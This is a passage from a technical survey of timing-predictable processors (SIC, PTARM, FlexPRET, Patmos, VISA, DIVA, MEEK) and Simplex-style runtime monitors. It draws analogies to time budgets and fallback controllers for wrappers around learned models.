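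The model's time budget has to leave room for whatever follows it. Suppose a robot must begin to act within 12 seconds and its default action, such as slowing to a stop, takes half a second to start. The wrapper must then stop waiting for the model after 11.5 seconds. At 0.07 seconds per token, this allows about 160 tokens, or slightly fewer after allowing for the time to process the prompt. This count assumes a typical speed, which a busy server may not reach, so the wrapper must use a timer to guarantee the limit. The timer and the default action also need to run on hardware that the model cannot delay. If the model's answer arrives after the default action has begun, the wrapper should discard it because the scene it describes may have changed.

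A smaller model is a weaker default than a fixed action because it also generates tokens and needs its own budget. Any default must be safe in the robot's current situation, and ensuring this is the central problem in designing fallback controllers. With a budget, an adversary who can slow the model can no longer delay the robot indefinitely, but can still trigger the default action repeatedly. For example, they could make a delivery robot stop at every corner, leaving it safe but of little use.

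## Whether predictable timing requires giving up speed

A robot that stops whenever its model is slow responds on time but gets less done. Engineers who design processors for real-time systems have long argued about whether predictable timing always requires giving up speed. Several teams have built processors that test whether it does, and their measurements mostly favour the view that only certain features make timing hard to predict, so a designer can leave those out and keep most of the speed. If the same is true of wrappers, a builder can make their timing predictable without slowing them much.

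### The dispute over pipelines and caches

According to Berg and colleagues, the real-time computing researchers Colnarič and Halang considered every modern performance feature unsuitable for a predictable processor. They proposed a machine with several processors in different roles and no caches, pipelines or other features whose behaviour changes as a program runs.

Berg and colleagues disagreed in 2004. They accepted that an engineer working by hand can time only a non-pipelined processor whose instructions each take a fixed time. But software tools had become able to track the contents of a pipeline and a cache through a whole program, so a processor could have both and still allow safe, tight bounds. The tools could not make up for a badly designed processor, however. Designers had to plan for predictability from the start, and Berg and colleagues gave them five principles:

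- Recoverability: the analyst can regain lost information about the machine's state, which the ColdFire 5307's cache counter makes impossible.
- Minimal variation: an instruction takes the same time whenever possible. The ARM9 processor finishes some multiplications early, depending on the numbers. This improves the average, but the analyst has to allow for a range of times.
- Non-interference: the parts of the processor affect each other as little as possible. If instructions and data share a cache, each can push the other out.
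- Determinism: the hardware always behaves the same way in the same state, and its timing depends only on state that an analyst can know or recover.
- Comprehensive documentation: the manufacturer publishes the timing of every instruction and unit, preferably as a simulator that is accurate to the clock cycle.

These principles do not rule out a pipeline. Berg and colleagues sketched a processor with the usual five stages and separate instruction and data caches, each of which replaces the least recently used line. The processor predicts that only backward branches, such as those at the end of a loop, will be taken. This rule is right 60 to 70% of the time in typical embedded programs. Because the rule is fixed, the analyst always knows what the processor will predict, unlike with predictors that learn from recent branches.

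They judged each feature by whether it lowers the time bound. A cache that speeds up the average run doesn't lower the bound if the analyst still has to assume that every access misses. In their own design, adding a data cache meant that a delay to one instruction could affect others arbitrarily far ahead, so the analysis tool had to explore many possible pipeline states instead of adding up the times of short stretches of code. The processor was only a design on paper, so they still had no working example to support their argument.

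### How a small delay grows

The main obstacle is the timing anomaly, which Lundqvist and Stenström first described in 1999. The two kinds are counter-intuitive anomalies, in which a local speed-up makes the whole run slower, and amplification anomalies, in which a local delay causes a larger delay overall.

*Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines* (Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues, 2025) traces an amplification anomaly through an ordinary pipeline without branch prediction. The processor has separate caches for instructions and data, but both use one bus to reach main memory. Each access to main memory occupies the bus for three cycles without interruption. If a load and an instruction fetch request the bus in the same cycle, the load goes first.

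Four instructions, A to D, enter the pipeline in that order. B and C need data that is not in the cache, and D is missing from the instruction cache. The two runs differ only in whether A's data is in the cache. If it is, A spends one cycle in the memory stage. Otherwise, it spends three. The table shows the cycles in which each instruction uses the bus.

| | A's data in the cache | A's data missing |
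|---|---|---|
| A's load | does not need the bus | 4–6 |
| B's load | 7–9 | 7–9 |
| C's load | 10–12 | 10–12 |
| D's fetch | 4–6 | 13–15 |
| D finishes in cycle | 14 | 19 |

When A's data is in the cache, the bus is free in cycle 4 and D's fetch uses it. B is ready to load one cycle later but must wait until cycle 7, so D has delayed B, an older instruction. When A's data is missing, A uses the bus first. B and C then have priority over D, whose fetch cannot start until cycle 13, so a two-cycle delay to A becomes a five-cycle delay to D.

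An analyst who timed the faster run and added two cycles for the miss would get a bound of 16 cycles, which is unsafe because the real figure is 19. Engineers often calculate bounds this way, especially when several programs share a memory and may delay one another.

In a counter-intuitive anomaly, one instruction finishes sooner but the program takes longer. Rouizi and colleagues give an example from an out-of-order processor, which runs instructions as soon as their inputs are ready instead of in program order. B needs the result of A, and D needs the result of C. B and C each need the same arithmetic unit for three cycles. If A takes three cycles, C gets the unit first, D can start early, and all four instructions finish in 13 cycles. If A takes only one cycle, B gets the unit first, C and D wait, and the total is 14 cycles.

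On such a processor, when an analysis tool cannot determine whether an access will hit the cache, it has to follow both possibilities rather than assume the slower one. Twenty uncertain accesses can produce 2²⁰ combinations, which is more than a million.

### A pipeline that accesses memory in order

Hahn's *On Static Execution-Time Analysis* (2018) describes a pipeline called the strictly in-order core (SIC) that avoids the first example's problem. SIC differs from an ordinary pipeline in two ways. After a branch, it fetches nothing until it has determined whether the program will jump. If the next instruction is missing from the instruction cache, the fetch waits until every earlier load and store has finished in the memory stage. SIC still has five stages, forwarding and both caches, and it can fetch an instruction from the cache while earlier loads are in progress.

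In the example, if A's data is in the cache, B uses the bus in cycles 5 to 7 under SIC, and C uses it in cycles 8 to 10. D's fetch follows in cycles 11 to 13, and D finishes in cycle 17. If A's data is missing, D finishes in cycle 19, so the two-cycle delay to A now lengthens the whole run by two cycles. SIC achieves this by making the faster run three cycles slower, while the slower run, which determines the bound, takes the same time as before.

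Hahn proves that SIC is monotonic. The pipeline's state consists of the stage each instruction has reached and the number of cycles it still needs there. One state is at least as advanced as another if every instruction has progressed at least as far. Monotonicity means that if one state is at least as advanced as another, it still will be after both advance by one cycle. Repeating this argument for each cycle shows that a run that starts at least as far along as another cannot finish later.

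The proof works because an instruction's progress in SIC depends only on older instructions. Suppose an instruction has reached the same point in two states, and all older instructions are at least as far along in the first state as in the second. If the instruction stalls in the first state, an older instruction must be blocking it, perhaps because it has not yet loaded a value or resolved a branch. That older instruction is no further along in the second state, so it blocks the younger one there too. The first state therefore never falls behind the second. In the ordinary pipeline, a younger instruction can delay an older one, as when D's fetch delays B's load.

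After a cache miss, no instruction is further along than it would have been after a hit. An analysis tool can therefore assume a miss whenever it cannot determine which will occur, and ignore the hit case. For twenty such accesses, it has to follow one case instead of up to about a million.

To measure how much speed is lost to predictable timing, Hahn built four processor cores on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable circuits. All four ran the same instructions and used the same memory system. One was a conventional pipeline with branch prediction, one was SIC, and one was a multicycle core that ran one instruction at a time. The fourth imitated one thread of PTARM, a processor that takes instructions from four programs in turn. The cycle counts in the table are averages over a large set of benchmark programs, and the ranges cover twelve combinations of cache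 size and memory speed.

| Core | Clock cycles, relative to the conventional pipeline | Maximum clock speed | Logic elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional pipeline | 1 | 62.0 MHz | 5,037 |
| SIC | 1.05 to 1.07 | 61.3 MHz | 5,046 |
| Multicycle | 1.96 to 2.53 | 65.1 MHz | 4,292 |
| One PTARM thread | 1.72 to 2.14 | 64.3 MHz | 4,294 |

SIC needed 5 to 7% more cycles than the conventional pipeline. The multicycle core needed at least twice as many as the conventional pipeline in most configurations, and up to four times as many for some programs, but it used 15% less logic and could run at a 5% higher clock speed. The differences were smaller for programs compiled without optimisation, which is common in safety-critical systems. SIC needed only 1 to 3% more cycles for those programs. About half their instructions access memory, and all the cores spend much of their time waiting for it.

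The multicycle core takes roughly twice as long as a conventional pipelined core to run each program. SIC takes about 6% longer and has a proof that the worst local case is also the worst overall, though the multicycle core is still easier to time by hand. But these figures compare actual running times, measured with one fixed input per program and initially empty caches, so the ratio between the bounds on running time could be different.

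### What remains after the proof

Rouizi and colleagues checked SIC against formal definitions of both kinds of anomaly. They described SIC and a similar ordinary pipeline in TLA+, a language for specifying systems precisely, and used a program to compare every possible pair of runs for short instruction sequences. For SIC, checking sequences of up to five instructions meant comparing more than 21 million pairs and took eight days. The search found no counter-intuitive anomalies in either pipeline. They then proved that SIC cannot have any, assuming the two runs differ in only one cache hit or miss. The case where the runs differ in several is still an open problem.

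However, amplification anomalies do occur in SIC. In one example, A misses the data cache and uses the bus in cycles 4 to 6, and B, a load, hits the data cache in cycle 7. If D is in the instruction cache, it finishes in cycle 10. If not, its fetch must wait for both A and B, so it takes place in cycles 8 to 10 and D finishes in cycle 14. A miss takes only two cycles longer than a hit, but here it delays D by four.

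This does not contradict Hahn's proof, because the miss still leads to the slower run. The effect matters when engineers calculate a bound for the normal case and add a penalty for each possible delay. SIC's designers knew about it and had proved how large a penalty is always sufficient. In this example, their formula allows 15 cycles for a four-cycle delay, so the bound is safe but reserves time that the system could have used.

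The reliability of such proofs also depends on how well the model matches the chip. Gruin, Carle and colleagues (2023) point out in *Validation of Processor Timing Models Using Cycle-Accurate Timing Simulators* that engineers write these models by hand from the hardware description and easily make mistakes. Gruin and colleagues propose comparing the models with simulators to find such errors.

### Speculation without unpredictable timing

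SIC stops fetching at every branch. Most fast processors speculate, meaning they guess which way the branch will go and start work on the instructions that would follow. If the guess is wrong, they discard the work.

Discarding wrongly predicted work can take time, and a cache hit can make the delay longer. Suppose a processor predicts wrongly and fetches two instructions that it does not need. If the first is in the cache, the processor moves on to the second, which is not, and starts a long memory access that it cannot stop when it detects the error. If the first instruction had also been missing from the cache, the processor might have detected the error before requesting the second.

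Hahn suggests letting the processor speculate only while the instructions are in the cache. A wrong guess then never leaves a memory access in progress. A wrong guess can still change the order in which a cache replaces its lines, so a hit during speculation could cause a miss much later. To prevent this, the hardware could keep a second copy of the replacement order and adopt it only if the guess proves right. Hahn proposes these ideas without proving that they work.

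The MINOTAuR processor shows that some speculation is compatible with such a proof. It is a modified version of Ariane, an open-source core now called CVA6. *Speculative Execution and Timing Predictability in an Open Source RISC-V Core* describes the first version, which follows SIC's approach but allows limited speculation. The designers proved that its timing was still free of anomalies, and it was 10% slower than Ariane on average. A later paper, *MINOTAuR*, adds a return address stack, which predicts where the program will continue when a function ends, and support for any cache replacement rule. With these additions, the core performs as well as Ariane but takes up more chip area.

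But Ariane is a fairly simple processor, and nobody has a general method for more aggressive designs. CEA, the French research organisation, advertised a doctoral project to look for one, *Reconciling predictability and performance in processor architectures for critical systems*, starting in October 2026. The student is to adapt a high-performance version of Ariane and define a general scheme for predictable speculation. CEA also writes that existing restrictions "inevitably impact performance", which suggests that it does not think MINOTAuR's result settles the question.

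### Overlapping instructions from different programs

Precision-timed (PRET) processors avoid most hazards by interleaving instructions from different programs. PTARM, one of these designs, holds four programs at once, each with its own set of registers, and starts an instruction from each in turn. By the time a program's next instruction enters the pipeline, its previous one has finished the stages that could cause a hazard, so the processor needs no forwarding or branch prediction. Each program runs as if on a multicycle processor, although the hardware is always working on several instructions.

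A single program runs slowly on PTARM because it can use only a quarter of the cycles. Hahn estimates that it takes 2.11 times as long as on SIC, after allowing for PTARM's faster clock and the cache space that four programs share. But PTARM can run four programs at once with about 15.5% more logic than SIC, so for the same amount of logic it completes 4 / (2.11 × 1.155) = 1.64 times as many instructions per second. PTARM is therefore the better choice for several independent tasks, though SIC is better when there is one urgent task.

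FlexPRET removes part of this compromise. Zimmer (2015), in *Predictable Processors for Mixed-Criticality Systems and Precision-Timed I/O*, describes a processor that reserves particular cycles for critical tasks and lets less critical tasks use any left over. A task running alone can use every cycle. The table gives the average number of cycles per instruction, for the whole processor, for FlexPRET, a conventional pipeline, and a processor that always rotates among four programs. Zimmer calculated these averages from measurements on six benchmark programs.

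| Tasks running | Conventional pipeline | Fixed rotation of four | FlexPRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 2 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |

With a fixed rotation, the processor needs at least three tasks to be faster than the conventional pipeline. FlexPRET matches the conventional pipeline's speed when running one task and exceeds it when running more.

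FlexPRET's timing is easy to calculate even when a single task gets every cycle, so that its own instructions overlap. A load always takes two cycles, a jump or taken branch takes three, and ordinary arithmetic takes one. An engineer can add up these times by hand for any path through a program, as on a multicycle processor. If 25% of instructions are loads, 10% jump, and the rest take one cycle, the average is (0.25 × 2) + (0.10 × 3) + (0.65 × 1) = 1.45 cycles per instruction.

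This works partly because FlexPRET uses scratchpad memory instead of a cache. Scratchpad memory is small and fast, and the program controls its contents directly. All six benchmark programs fit in it. For a larger program, the programmer or compiler would have to plan when to move code and data in and out.

### Patmos

Schoeberl's group tested its measure of worst-case performance on Patmos, a processor that can start two instructions in the same cycle. The compiler chooses the pairs in advance, so the hardware does no scheduling while the program runs. An instruction's execution time never depends on the values it uses or on earlier instructions, except when there is a cache miss. The instruction cache loads a whole function at a time, which makes it easier to work out where misses can occur.

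*Patmos*, by Schoeberl, Puffitsch and colleagues, compares the Patmos processor with three others that engineers commonly build on FPGAs. The comparison uses scores from CoreMark, a benchmark for embedded processors, divided by the clock speed in megahertz. The table includes the best result for each competitor.

| Processor | CoreMark per MHz | Clock speed | CoreMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patmos, two instructions at a time | 2.19 | 80 MHz | 175 |
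| Patmos, one at a time | 1.97 | 80 MHz | 158 |
| LEON3 | 1.96 | 100 MHz | 196 |
| MicroBlaze | 1.90 | 125 MHz | 238 |
| NIOS II/f | 1.87 | 100 MHz | 187 |

Patmos does the most work per clock cycle, but all three competitors score higher because they run at higher clock speeds. Since the processors ran on different chips, the table does not show whether Patmos's design limits its clock speed. The benchmark also fits in the caches, so it tests the pipeline but not Patmos's unusual memory system. Letting Patmos start two instructions at a time improved its score by only 11%, while requiring about two-thirds more logic in the standard configuration.

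The same paper compares the bounds with measured times for 13 tasks from PapaBench, a benchmark based on real flight-control software. To make the comparison fair, the bounds counted each piece of code only as often as it had run in the tests. One bound exactly matched its task's longest measured time, and the loosest exceeded its task's longest time by about 180%. The analysis tool assumed that every access to the data cache would miss. In a repeat of the test with an ideal data cache, about a third of the bounds were exact and more than half were within 5%. Much of the looseness had therefore come from how the tool handled the data cache. The pipeline was the same in both tests and did not prevent exact bounds.

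### Neural-network hardware with a fixed schedule

The arithmetic in a neural network can combine speed and predictability better than a general-purpose program can. A general-purpose program may use a calculated value to decide which instruction to run next or which part of memory to read, so the processor has to wait for the value or guess it. A fixed feed-forward network performs the same multiplications in the same order and reads its weights from the same addresses for every input.

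A compiler can therefore plan the whole calculation in advance. The small network described earlier needs 4,864 multiplications, which take 4,864 cycles on a circuit that performs one per cycle. A circuit with 64 multipliers takes 76 cycles if the schedule keeps them all busy, plus a fixed time to load the data and add up the results. The second circuit is up to 64 times as fast, and its timing is just as predictable.

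Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), used in its data centres from 2015, applies this principle on a large scale. It has a grid of 65,536 small multipliers and no branch prediction or out-of-order execution. The program explicitly moves data into on-chip memory instead of relying on a cache. The chip company Groq went further with a processor whose compiler decides the cycle in which each unit acts and each value moves.

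Vicuna is a smaller example for embedded systems. It is a vector unit that works alongside a simple in-order processor and applies one operation to many numbers at once. According to Rouizi and colleagues, its designers made its timing predictable using the same approach as SIC. As of 2025, though, nobody had checked Vicuna, Patmos or MINOTAuR against a formal definition of timing anomalies.

A fixed schedule can make each pass through a language model take the same amount of time, but the total response time can still vary with the length of the answer and the wait in the queue.

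### Which features make timing hard to predict

Sharing the memory bus is one source of unpredictable timing. A store buffer holds data on its way to memory so that the pipeline does not have to wait. *Enabling timing predictability in the presence of store buffers* (2023) reports that loads and the store buffer can compete for the bus in a way that makes even simple in-order pipelines unpredictable. A mechanism that controls access to the bus solved the problem and reduced performance by only about 2% on average. Designers can also avoid sharing the bus. Some microcontrollers have separate memories and buses for instructions and data, so a fetch never delays a load.

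Hidden state is harder to deal with. Many branch predictors combine the results of recent branches into a number that selects an entry in a table, so uncertainty about one branch may affect any later prediction. Berg and colleagues report that a model of the PowerPC 755 processor needed up to 1,000 possible states for a single instruction, and that analysts could rely on only half of its instruction cache. Whether analysts can recover the hidden state matters more than how much of it there is. A cache that replaces the least recently used line also has hidden state, but analysts can recover it.

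The strict view is strongest for out-of-order execution. Hahn considers adding enough arithmetic units to prevent instructions from competing, or making each unit release its results in program order. Either change would be expensive or give up much of the speed, and Hahn doubts it would be worth the effort. Many desktop and server processors depend on out-of-order execution for their performance, so making them predictable could slow them by far more than SIC's 6%.

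A similar effect can occur in software. Graham showed in 1969 that when several machines share a list of jobs, shortening some of the jobs can make the whole list take longer. A wrapper that sends each check to whichever server is free may have the same problem, so its builder cannot assume that a faster check always gives a faster response.

Colnarič and Halang were right to distrust features that make choices while a program runs, but they went too far in rejecting pipelines. SIC, MINOTAuR, FlexPRET and Patmos all overlap instructions, and their designers made timing predictable by controlling what the overlapping instructions share and how they can delay each other. Similarly, a wrapper could check several requests at once and still guarantee each a response time if each has a reserved share of the hardware or a limit on how long the others can delay it.

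## Processors that pair a fast unit with a simple one

The timing of out-of-order processors is hard to analyse, and the changes that would make them predictable would also remove much of their speed. Two research designs avoid this trade-off by leaving the fast processor complex and adding a simple mechanism to monitor it. The Virtual Simple Architecture (VISA) tracks how long the work takes, and DIVA checks the results. Like a wrapper around a learned component, both let engineers use a fast part they cannot fully analyse.

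### Time limits borrowed from a simpler processor

*Virtual Simple Architecture (VISA)* (Anantaraman, Seth and colleagues, 2003) describes a six-stage pipeline that runs instructions in program order and starts at most one per cycle. This pipeline need not be built, but existing tools can calculate WCET bounds for it. The program runs on a different processor, which handles up to four instructions per cycle, runs them out of order and predicts branches from past behaviour. This processor is nearly always faster than the simple pipeline, but nobody can prove that it always will be. For instance, a run of wrong branch predictions could make it slower for a while.

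The fast processor therefore has a simple mode that reproduces the timing of the plain pipeline. In this mode it predicts branches by a fixed rule, sends instructions through one at a time and allows only one memory request in progress. The programmer divides the task into sub-tasks and gives each a checkpoint, the time by which it must finish for the processor to stay in fast mode.

The checkpoints follow from the deadline. If sub-task i is unfinished at its checkpoint, the processor needs enough time to switch modes, finish sub-task i in simple mode and then run every later sub-task in simple mode. The analysis covers only whole sub-tasks, so nobody can say how long the unfinished part of sub-task i will take. The rule assumes that the fast mode has done none of it and reserves the full bound:

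checkpoint i = deadline − switching time − (sum of the WCET bounds of sub-tasks i to s)

Here s is the number of the last sub-task. One of the test programs, a matrix multiplication, has ten sub-tasks, a total bound of 2,056 microseconds (µs) and a deadline of 2,300 µs. It usually takes 658 µs in fast mode. Suppose each sub-task has the same bound, 205.6 µs, and switching takes 4 µs. The first checkpoint is then 2,300 − 4 − 2,056 = 240 µs after the start, and the others follow at intervals of 205.6 µs.

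| Sub-task | Checkpoint (µs) | Usual finish in fast mode (µs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240.0 | 65.8 |
| 2 | 445.6 | 131.6 |
| 3 | 651.2 | 197.4 |
| 10 | 2,090.4 | 658.0 |

If sub-task 3 is still running at 651.2 µs, the processor switches to simple mode, which takes until 655.2 µs. Eight sub-tasks remain, including the whole of sub-task 3, and they take at most 8 × 205.6 = 1,644.8 µs. The task therefore finishes no later than 2,300 µs, which is the deadline.

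The scheme depends on dividing the task into sub-tasks. With the task in one piece, the only checkpoint would be at 240 µs, and the fast mode would miss it every time. Two equal pieces would also fail, since the first would take 329 µs. With three, the first piece finishes at about 219 µs and the scheme works. Each finished piece reduces the work the processor has to reserve time for.

A hardware counter enforces the checkpoints. At a clock speed of 1 GHz, it starts at 240,000 and goes down by one every cycle. At the start of each new sub-task, the program adds the gap between the previous checkpoint and the next, here 205,600 cycles. If the counter reaches zero, the processor switches to simple mode.

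The guarantee depends on the rest of a sub-task, when run in simple mode, never taking longer than the bound for the whole sub-task. Caches could in principle break this assumption, because after a wrong branch prediction the fast mode may load useless data and push out data that should still be cached according to the analysis.

### What the fast mode gains and costs

Anantaraman and colleagues tested the design in a simulator on six programs, running each 200 times in a row. The fast processor was 3.1 to 5.8 times as fast as a real version of the plain pipeline. They used the spare time to slow the clock and save power, since finishing early doesn't make a deadline safer. With tight deadlines, the plain processor had to run at 800 to 900 MHz and the fast one at only 150 to 325 MHz, which reduced power consumption by 43 to 61%. Because a plain processor might reach a higher clock speed at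 the same voltage, they also tested it with a 50% speed advantage, and the saving fell to 10 to 38%.

The fast mode never missed a checkpoint in the ordinary runs. To make it miss some, the team emptied the caches and the branch predictor before 10, 20 or 30% of the runs. Three of the six programs then missed checkpoints but still met their deadlines. The test of the guarantee was incomplete because the analysis tool could not yet handle the data cache. The team added time for cache misses by hand, using counts from actual runs, and those counts are not a safe bound.

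*Enforcing Safety of Real-Time Schedules on Contemporary Processors* (Anantaraman, Seth and colleagues, 2004) examines how much extra time a schedule needs to try the fast mode. If the deadline left no time beyond the bound and the switch, the first checkpoint would fall at time zero. The schedule must therefore include a headstart long enough for the fast mode to finish its first sub-task. Later sub-tasks usually need less because they can use the time saved by earlier ones. In the matrix example, the headstart is 65.8 µs, or about 3% of the bound, and smaller sub-tasks would reduce it further.

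Some schedules have no room even for that. The 2004 paper suggests starting such tasks in simple mode and switching to fast mode once the sub-tasks have finished far enough ahead of their bounds. This would not help the matrix multiplication, which takes 2,050 µs on the plain processor, only 6 µs less than its bound. It suits programs with loose bounds, such as a sorting program in the same tests that had a bound of 3,508 µs and took 1,755 µs. When several tasks shared a processor, the design used 19 to 58% less energy than a plain processor.

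The group moved on to other designs soon afterwards. El-Haj-Mahmoud, AL-Zawawi and colleagues (2005) divided a single in-order processor into several virtual ones that cannot delay each other. Anantaraman (2006), in *Analysis-Managed Processor (AMP)*, combined VISA with direct analysis of the parts of a program that tools can analyze on the complex processor. The publication list on NC State's *Architectures for Real-Time* page ends in 2006.

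Research on mixed-criticality systems, in which important and less important tasks share a processor, uses a related method that gives each important task an optimistic and a pessimistic time estimate. If a task exceeds its optimistic estimate, the system delays or drops less important tasks to make room, whereas VISA's simple mode still completes all the work. *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026) reports that current open-source hypervisors, which let several operating systems share an embedded processor, do not implement the mixed-criticality method. They give each task a fixed share of the processor or a fixed priority instead. *QFabric* (2026) describes a system that reacts to lateness by moving a slow task elsewhere on the same board after checking that the move is allowed. Its time limits come from measurements, so it offers no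 worst-case guarantee.

### A checker that recomputes every result

VISA assumes that the fast processor's results are correct. Errors were a real concern in 1999, since Intel had spent an estimated $475 million replacing Pentium processors that occasionally got divisions wrong. Testing misses such errors because a processor has too many possible states to check. In *DIVA*, Austin (1999) gives the example of a processor with 32 registers of 32 bits, two 8-kilobyte caches and 300 pins, which has at least 2¹³²³⁹⁶ starting states. Formal proofs could cover simple pipelines but not complex out-of-order ones.

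Austin's solution allows errors in the complex core but catches them before they take effect. The core can run instructions out of order, but it holds back the results. It then passes each finished instruction to a checker in program order, along with its inputs and result. The checker repeats the operation on those inputs and compares the results. In parallel, it reads the registers and memory again to confirm that the inputs were right. If both checks pass, the result becomes permanent. Otherwise, the checker substitutes the correct value, clears the pipeline and restarts the core at the next instruction.

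Suppose a program calculates x = 3 + 4, then y = x × 5, then z = y − 6. The core can't multiply until it has x or subtract until it has y. But the checker receives all three calculations with their results, so it can check them at the same time: 3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 5 = 35 and 35 − 6 = 29. If the core had wrongly made x equal to 8, the second and third would be 8 × 5 = 40 and 40 − 6 = 34, which are both correct arithmetic. The checker would reject the first, set x to 7, discard the other two and restart the core at the multiplication.

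If the core stops producing results, a timer expires after 60 cycles and the checker executes the next instruction itself. The checker could run an entire program this way, though very slowly.

### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

The checker does as much arithmetic as the core. It saves hardware by leaving out the parts that choose which instructions to run next and when, such as branch predictors and schedulers. Because the inputs and proposed results are already available, one instruction almost never has to wait for another, so the checker needs hardly any of the stall and forwarding logic of an ordinary pipeline.

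The checker must match the core's throughput, but its latency matters much less. It can use slow, simple adders and spread each check over many stages, provided it starts new checks often enough. When Austin made the checker four times as long, the programs ran only 0.8% slower.

LLM-42 benefits from the same effect when it verifies a few dozen existing tokens in a single pass.

For some problems, checking an answer also takes less arithmetic than finding it. Finding a factor of 4,294,967,297 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 116 divisions, while confirming that it equals 641 × 6,700,417 takes one multiplication.

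In simulations of nine programs, DIVA slowed the core by 3% on average and 14% at worst. Nearly all of the delay came from the core and the checker competing for access to the data cache. Adding one more connection to the cache cut the average slowdown to 0.1%. An error every 1,000 cycles slowed the core by only 2.6%, so the core could make errors fairly often without losing much speed.

These results depend on a checker that is always right. DIVA also assumes that error-correcting codes protect the registers and memory, and that the checker receives an accurate record of the instructions the core fetched. Austin argued that the checker's simplicity should make it much easier to verify than the core, and that designers could reuse it from one processor to the next. In 1999 he had not yet built the checker or completed a formal proof. Still, a simpler checker with a different design has an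 advantage over a second copy of the core, because two copies with the same design error would produce the same wrong answer.

### Small cores that check a large one

Recent designs check longer stretches of a program instead of single instructions. *MEEK* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) connects one large out-of-order core to four small in-order ones. The large core records its registers at intervals of at most 5,000 instructions and logs every value it reads from or writes to memory. Each small core reruns one segment from the recorded registers, using the log. If every segment ends in the state where the next begins, the whole run is correct. The small cores are slower, but they can work on different segments at the same time.

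MEEK slowed one set of test programs by 1.4% on average and a second set by 4.4%. The program that slowed most, by 22%, had many divisions, which the small checker cores perform slowly. On the second set, the slowdown fell from 55% with two small cores to 0.3% with six. Four small cores added 25.8% to the chip area, whereas a full second copy of the large core would add at least 100%.

Unlike DIVA, MEEK lets results take effect before it checks them. It usually finds an error within a microsecond and took at most 2.7 µs in the tests. Car safety standards allow milliseconds for a response, so this is fast enough to stop a machine safely, but it would be too late to prevent an irreversible action.

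MEEK checked ordinary programs but not the operating system. *PEEK* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the operating system. This accounted for only 5% of the work, but the first attempt nearly doubled running times because each record now had to include 347 control registers as well as the usual 64. Programs never used most of the control registers, so PEEK copies only those that have changed. This reduced the slowdown to about 2%, with 27% more chip area. The team has also had a smaller version made in silicon.

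The large and small cores could also deadlock. The large core could be waiting for a small core to clear its log while the small core was waiting for data that the large core had locked. PEEK detects this and makes the small core finish its check first. A software wrapper could deadlock in the same way if its checks need a database that the model's unfinished task has locked.

When Wang and colleagues inserted faults to test PEEK, they left out the branch predictor. A faulty predictor cannot make results wrong, because the processor discards any work based on a wrong guess. Branch predictors learn from past branches, and nobody has to prove that their guesses are right, so they are perhaps the closest thing inside a processor to a learned component with a perfect wrapper.

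### What each design guarantees

| | VISA | DIVA |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | When each sub-task finishes | The inputs and result of each instruction |
| Standard of comparison | Time bounds for a plain pipeline | The definition of each instruction |
| Response to a failure | Finishes the task in simple mode | Substitutes the right result and restarts the core |
| Guarantee | The task meets its deadline | The results are correct |
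| What engineers must trust | The bounds, the counter and the simple mode | The checker and the protected memory |

DIVA provides no useful time bound. Its timer ensures that an instruction completes roughly every 60 cycles, but the core normally completes about two per cycle, so a limit based on the timer would be around a hundred times the usual running time. VISA does ensure that an answer arrives on time, but it doesn't check whether the answer is correct.

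### When nobody can specify the right answer

Both designs have an exact standard for deciding when the fast part has failed. One checks whether a sub-task finished by its checkpoint, and the other checks results that the instruction set defines, such as the sum of two numbers. Most learned components have no such standard for their outputs. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write a rule that identifies a pedestrian in every image. A DIVA-style checker could repeat the network's multiplications and confirm that the hardware performed them correctly, but the network might still have missed a pedestrian.

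Austin distinguishes verification, which means checking that engineers built the chip correctly, from validation, which means checking that they chose the right chip to build. DIVA does only verification. With a learned component, validation is usually the harder of the two.

Repairing a wrong output is also a problem for wrappers around language models. DIVA's checker can do everything the core can do, only more slowly, and VISA's simple mode gives the same answer as the fast mode. A simple program that could do everything a language model can do would make the model unnecessary, so a wrapper can reject an output without being able to supply the right one.

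The time limit carries over better, because a deadline is exact no matter what the component does. The robot that had to stop waiting for its model after 11.5 seconds followed VISA's rule with a single sub-task, since it had to leave enough time for the default action.

Some outputs do have an exact test. A proof checker can accept or reject a mathematical proof regardless of who or what wrote it, so a model that writes proofs can be as unreliable as DIVA's core. For a machine that moves, engineers can often specify which situations are dangerous even if they can't specify the best action. The Simplex architecture uses this approach. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a version in which a monitor watches the state of the whole system, rather than judging whether the neural network's answer is right, and hands control to a simpler controller when necessary.

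## Simple safety controllers around learned controllers

The Simplex architecture lets a learned controller drive as long as a simpler, verified controller could still take over and keep the vehicle safe. Similarly, the Virtual Simple Architecture stays in fast mode as long as its simple mode could still meet the deadline. Simplex was originally meant to let engineers safely upgrade a control system while it was running, as Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues explain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025).

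A Simplex system has a learned controller, a fallback controller and a monitor that decides which controller acts. The monitor relies on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback controller can provably keep the system safe. A vehicle can be unharmed and still be outside this region. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no brakes could stop in time.

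### One control cycle

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, simulated a small rover that drives to a target through a field of obstacles. It has 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 metres per second (m/s) and brakes that slow it by 1.6 m/s every second. The fallback controller brakes to a stop, turns to a clear direction and drives on. The rover must always be able to stop at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and the designers add 0.01 m for objects that stick out between two sensors' lines of sight. At speed v, a state is recoverable if:

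distance to the nearest obstacle ≥ 0.2 + v²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.01

At full speed this comes to 0.41 m, and at half speed to 0.26 m. Every tenth of a second, the system does the following:

1. The sensors measure the rover's surroundings and speed.
2. The learned controller, a neural network, proposes an acceleration.
3. The monitor simulates the rover for one cycle with that acceleration.
4. If the simulated state is recoverable, the rover carries out the proposal. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over.

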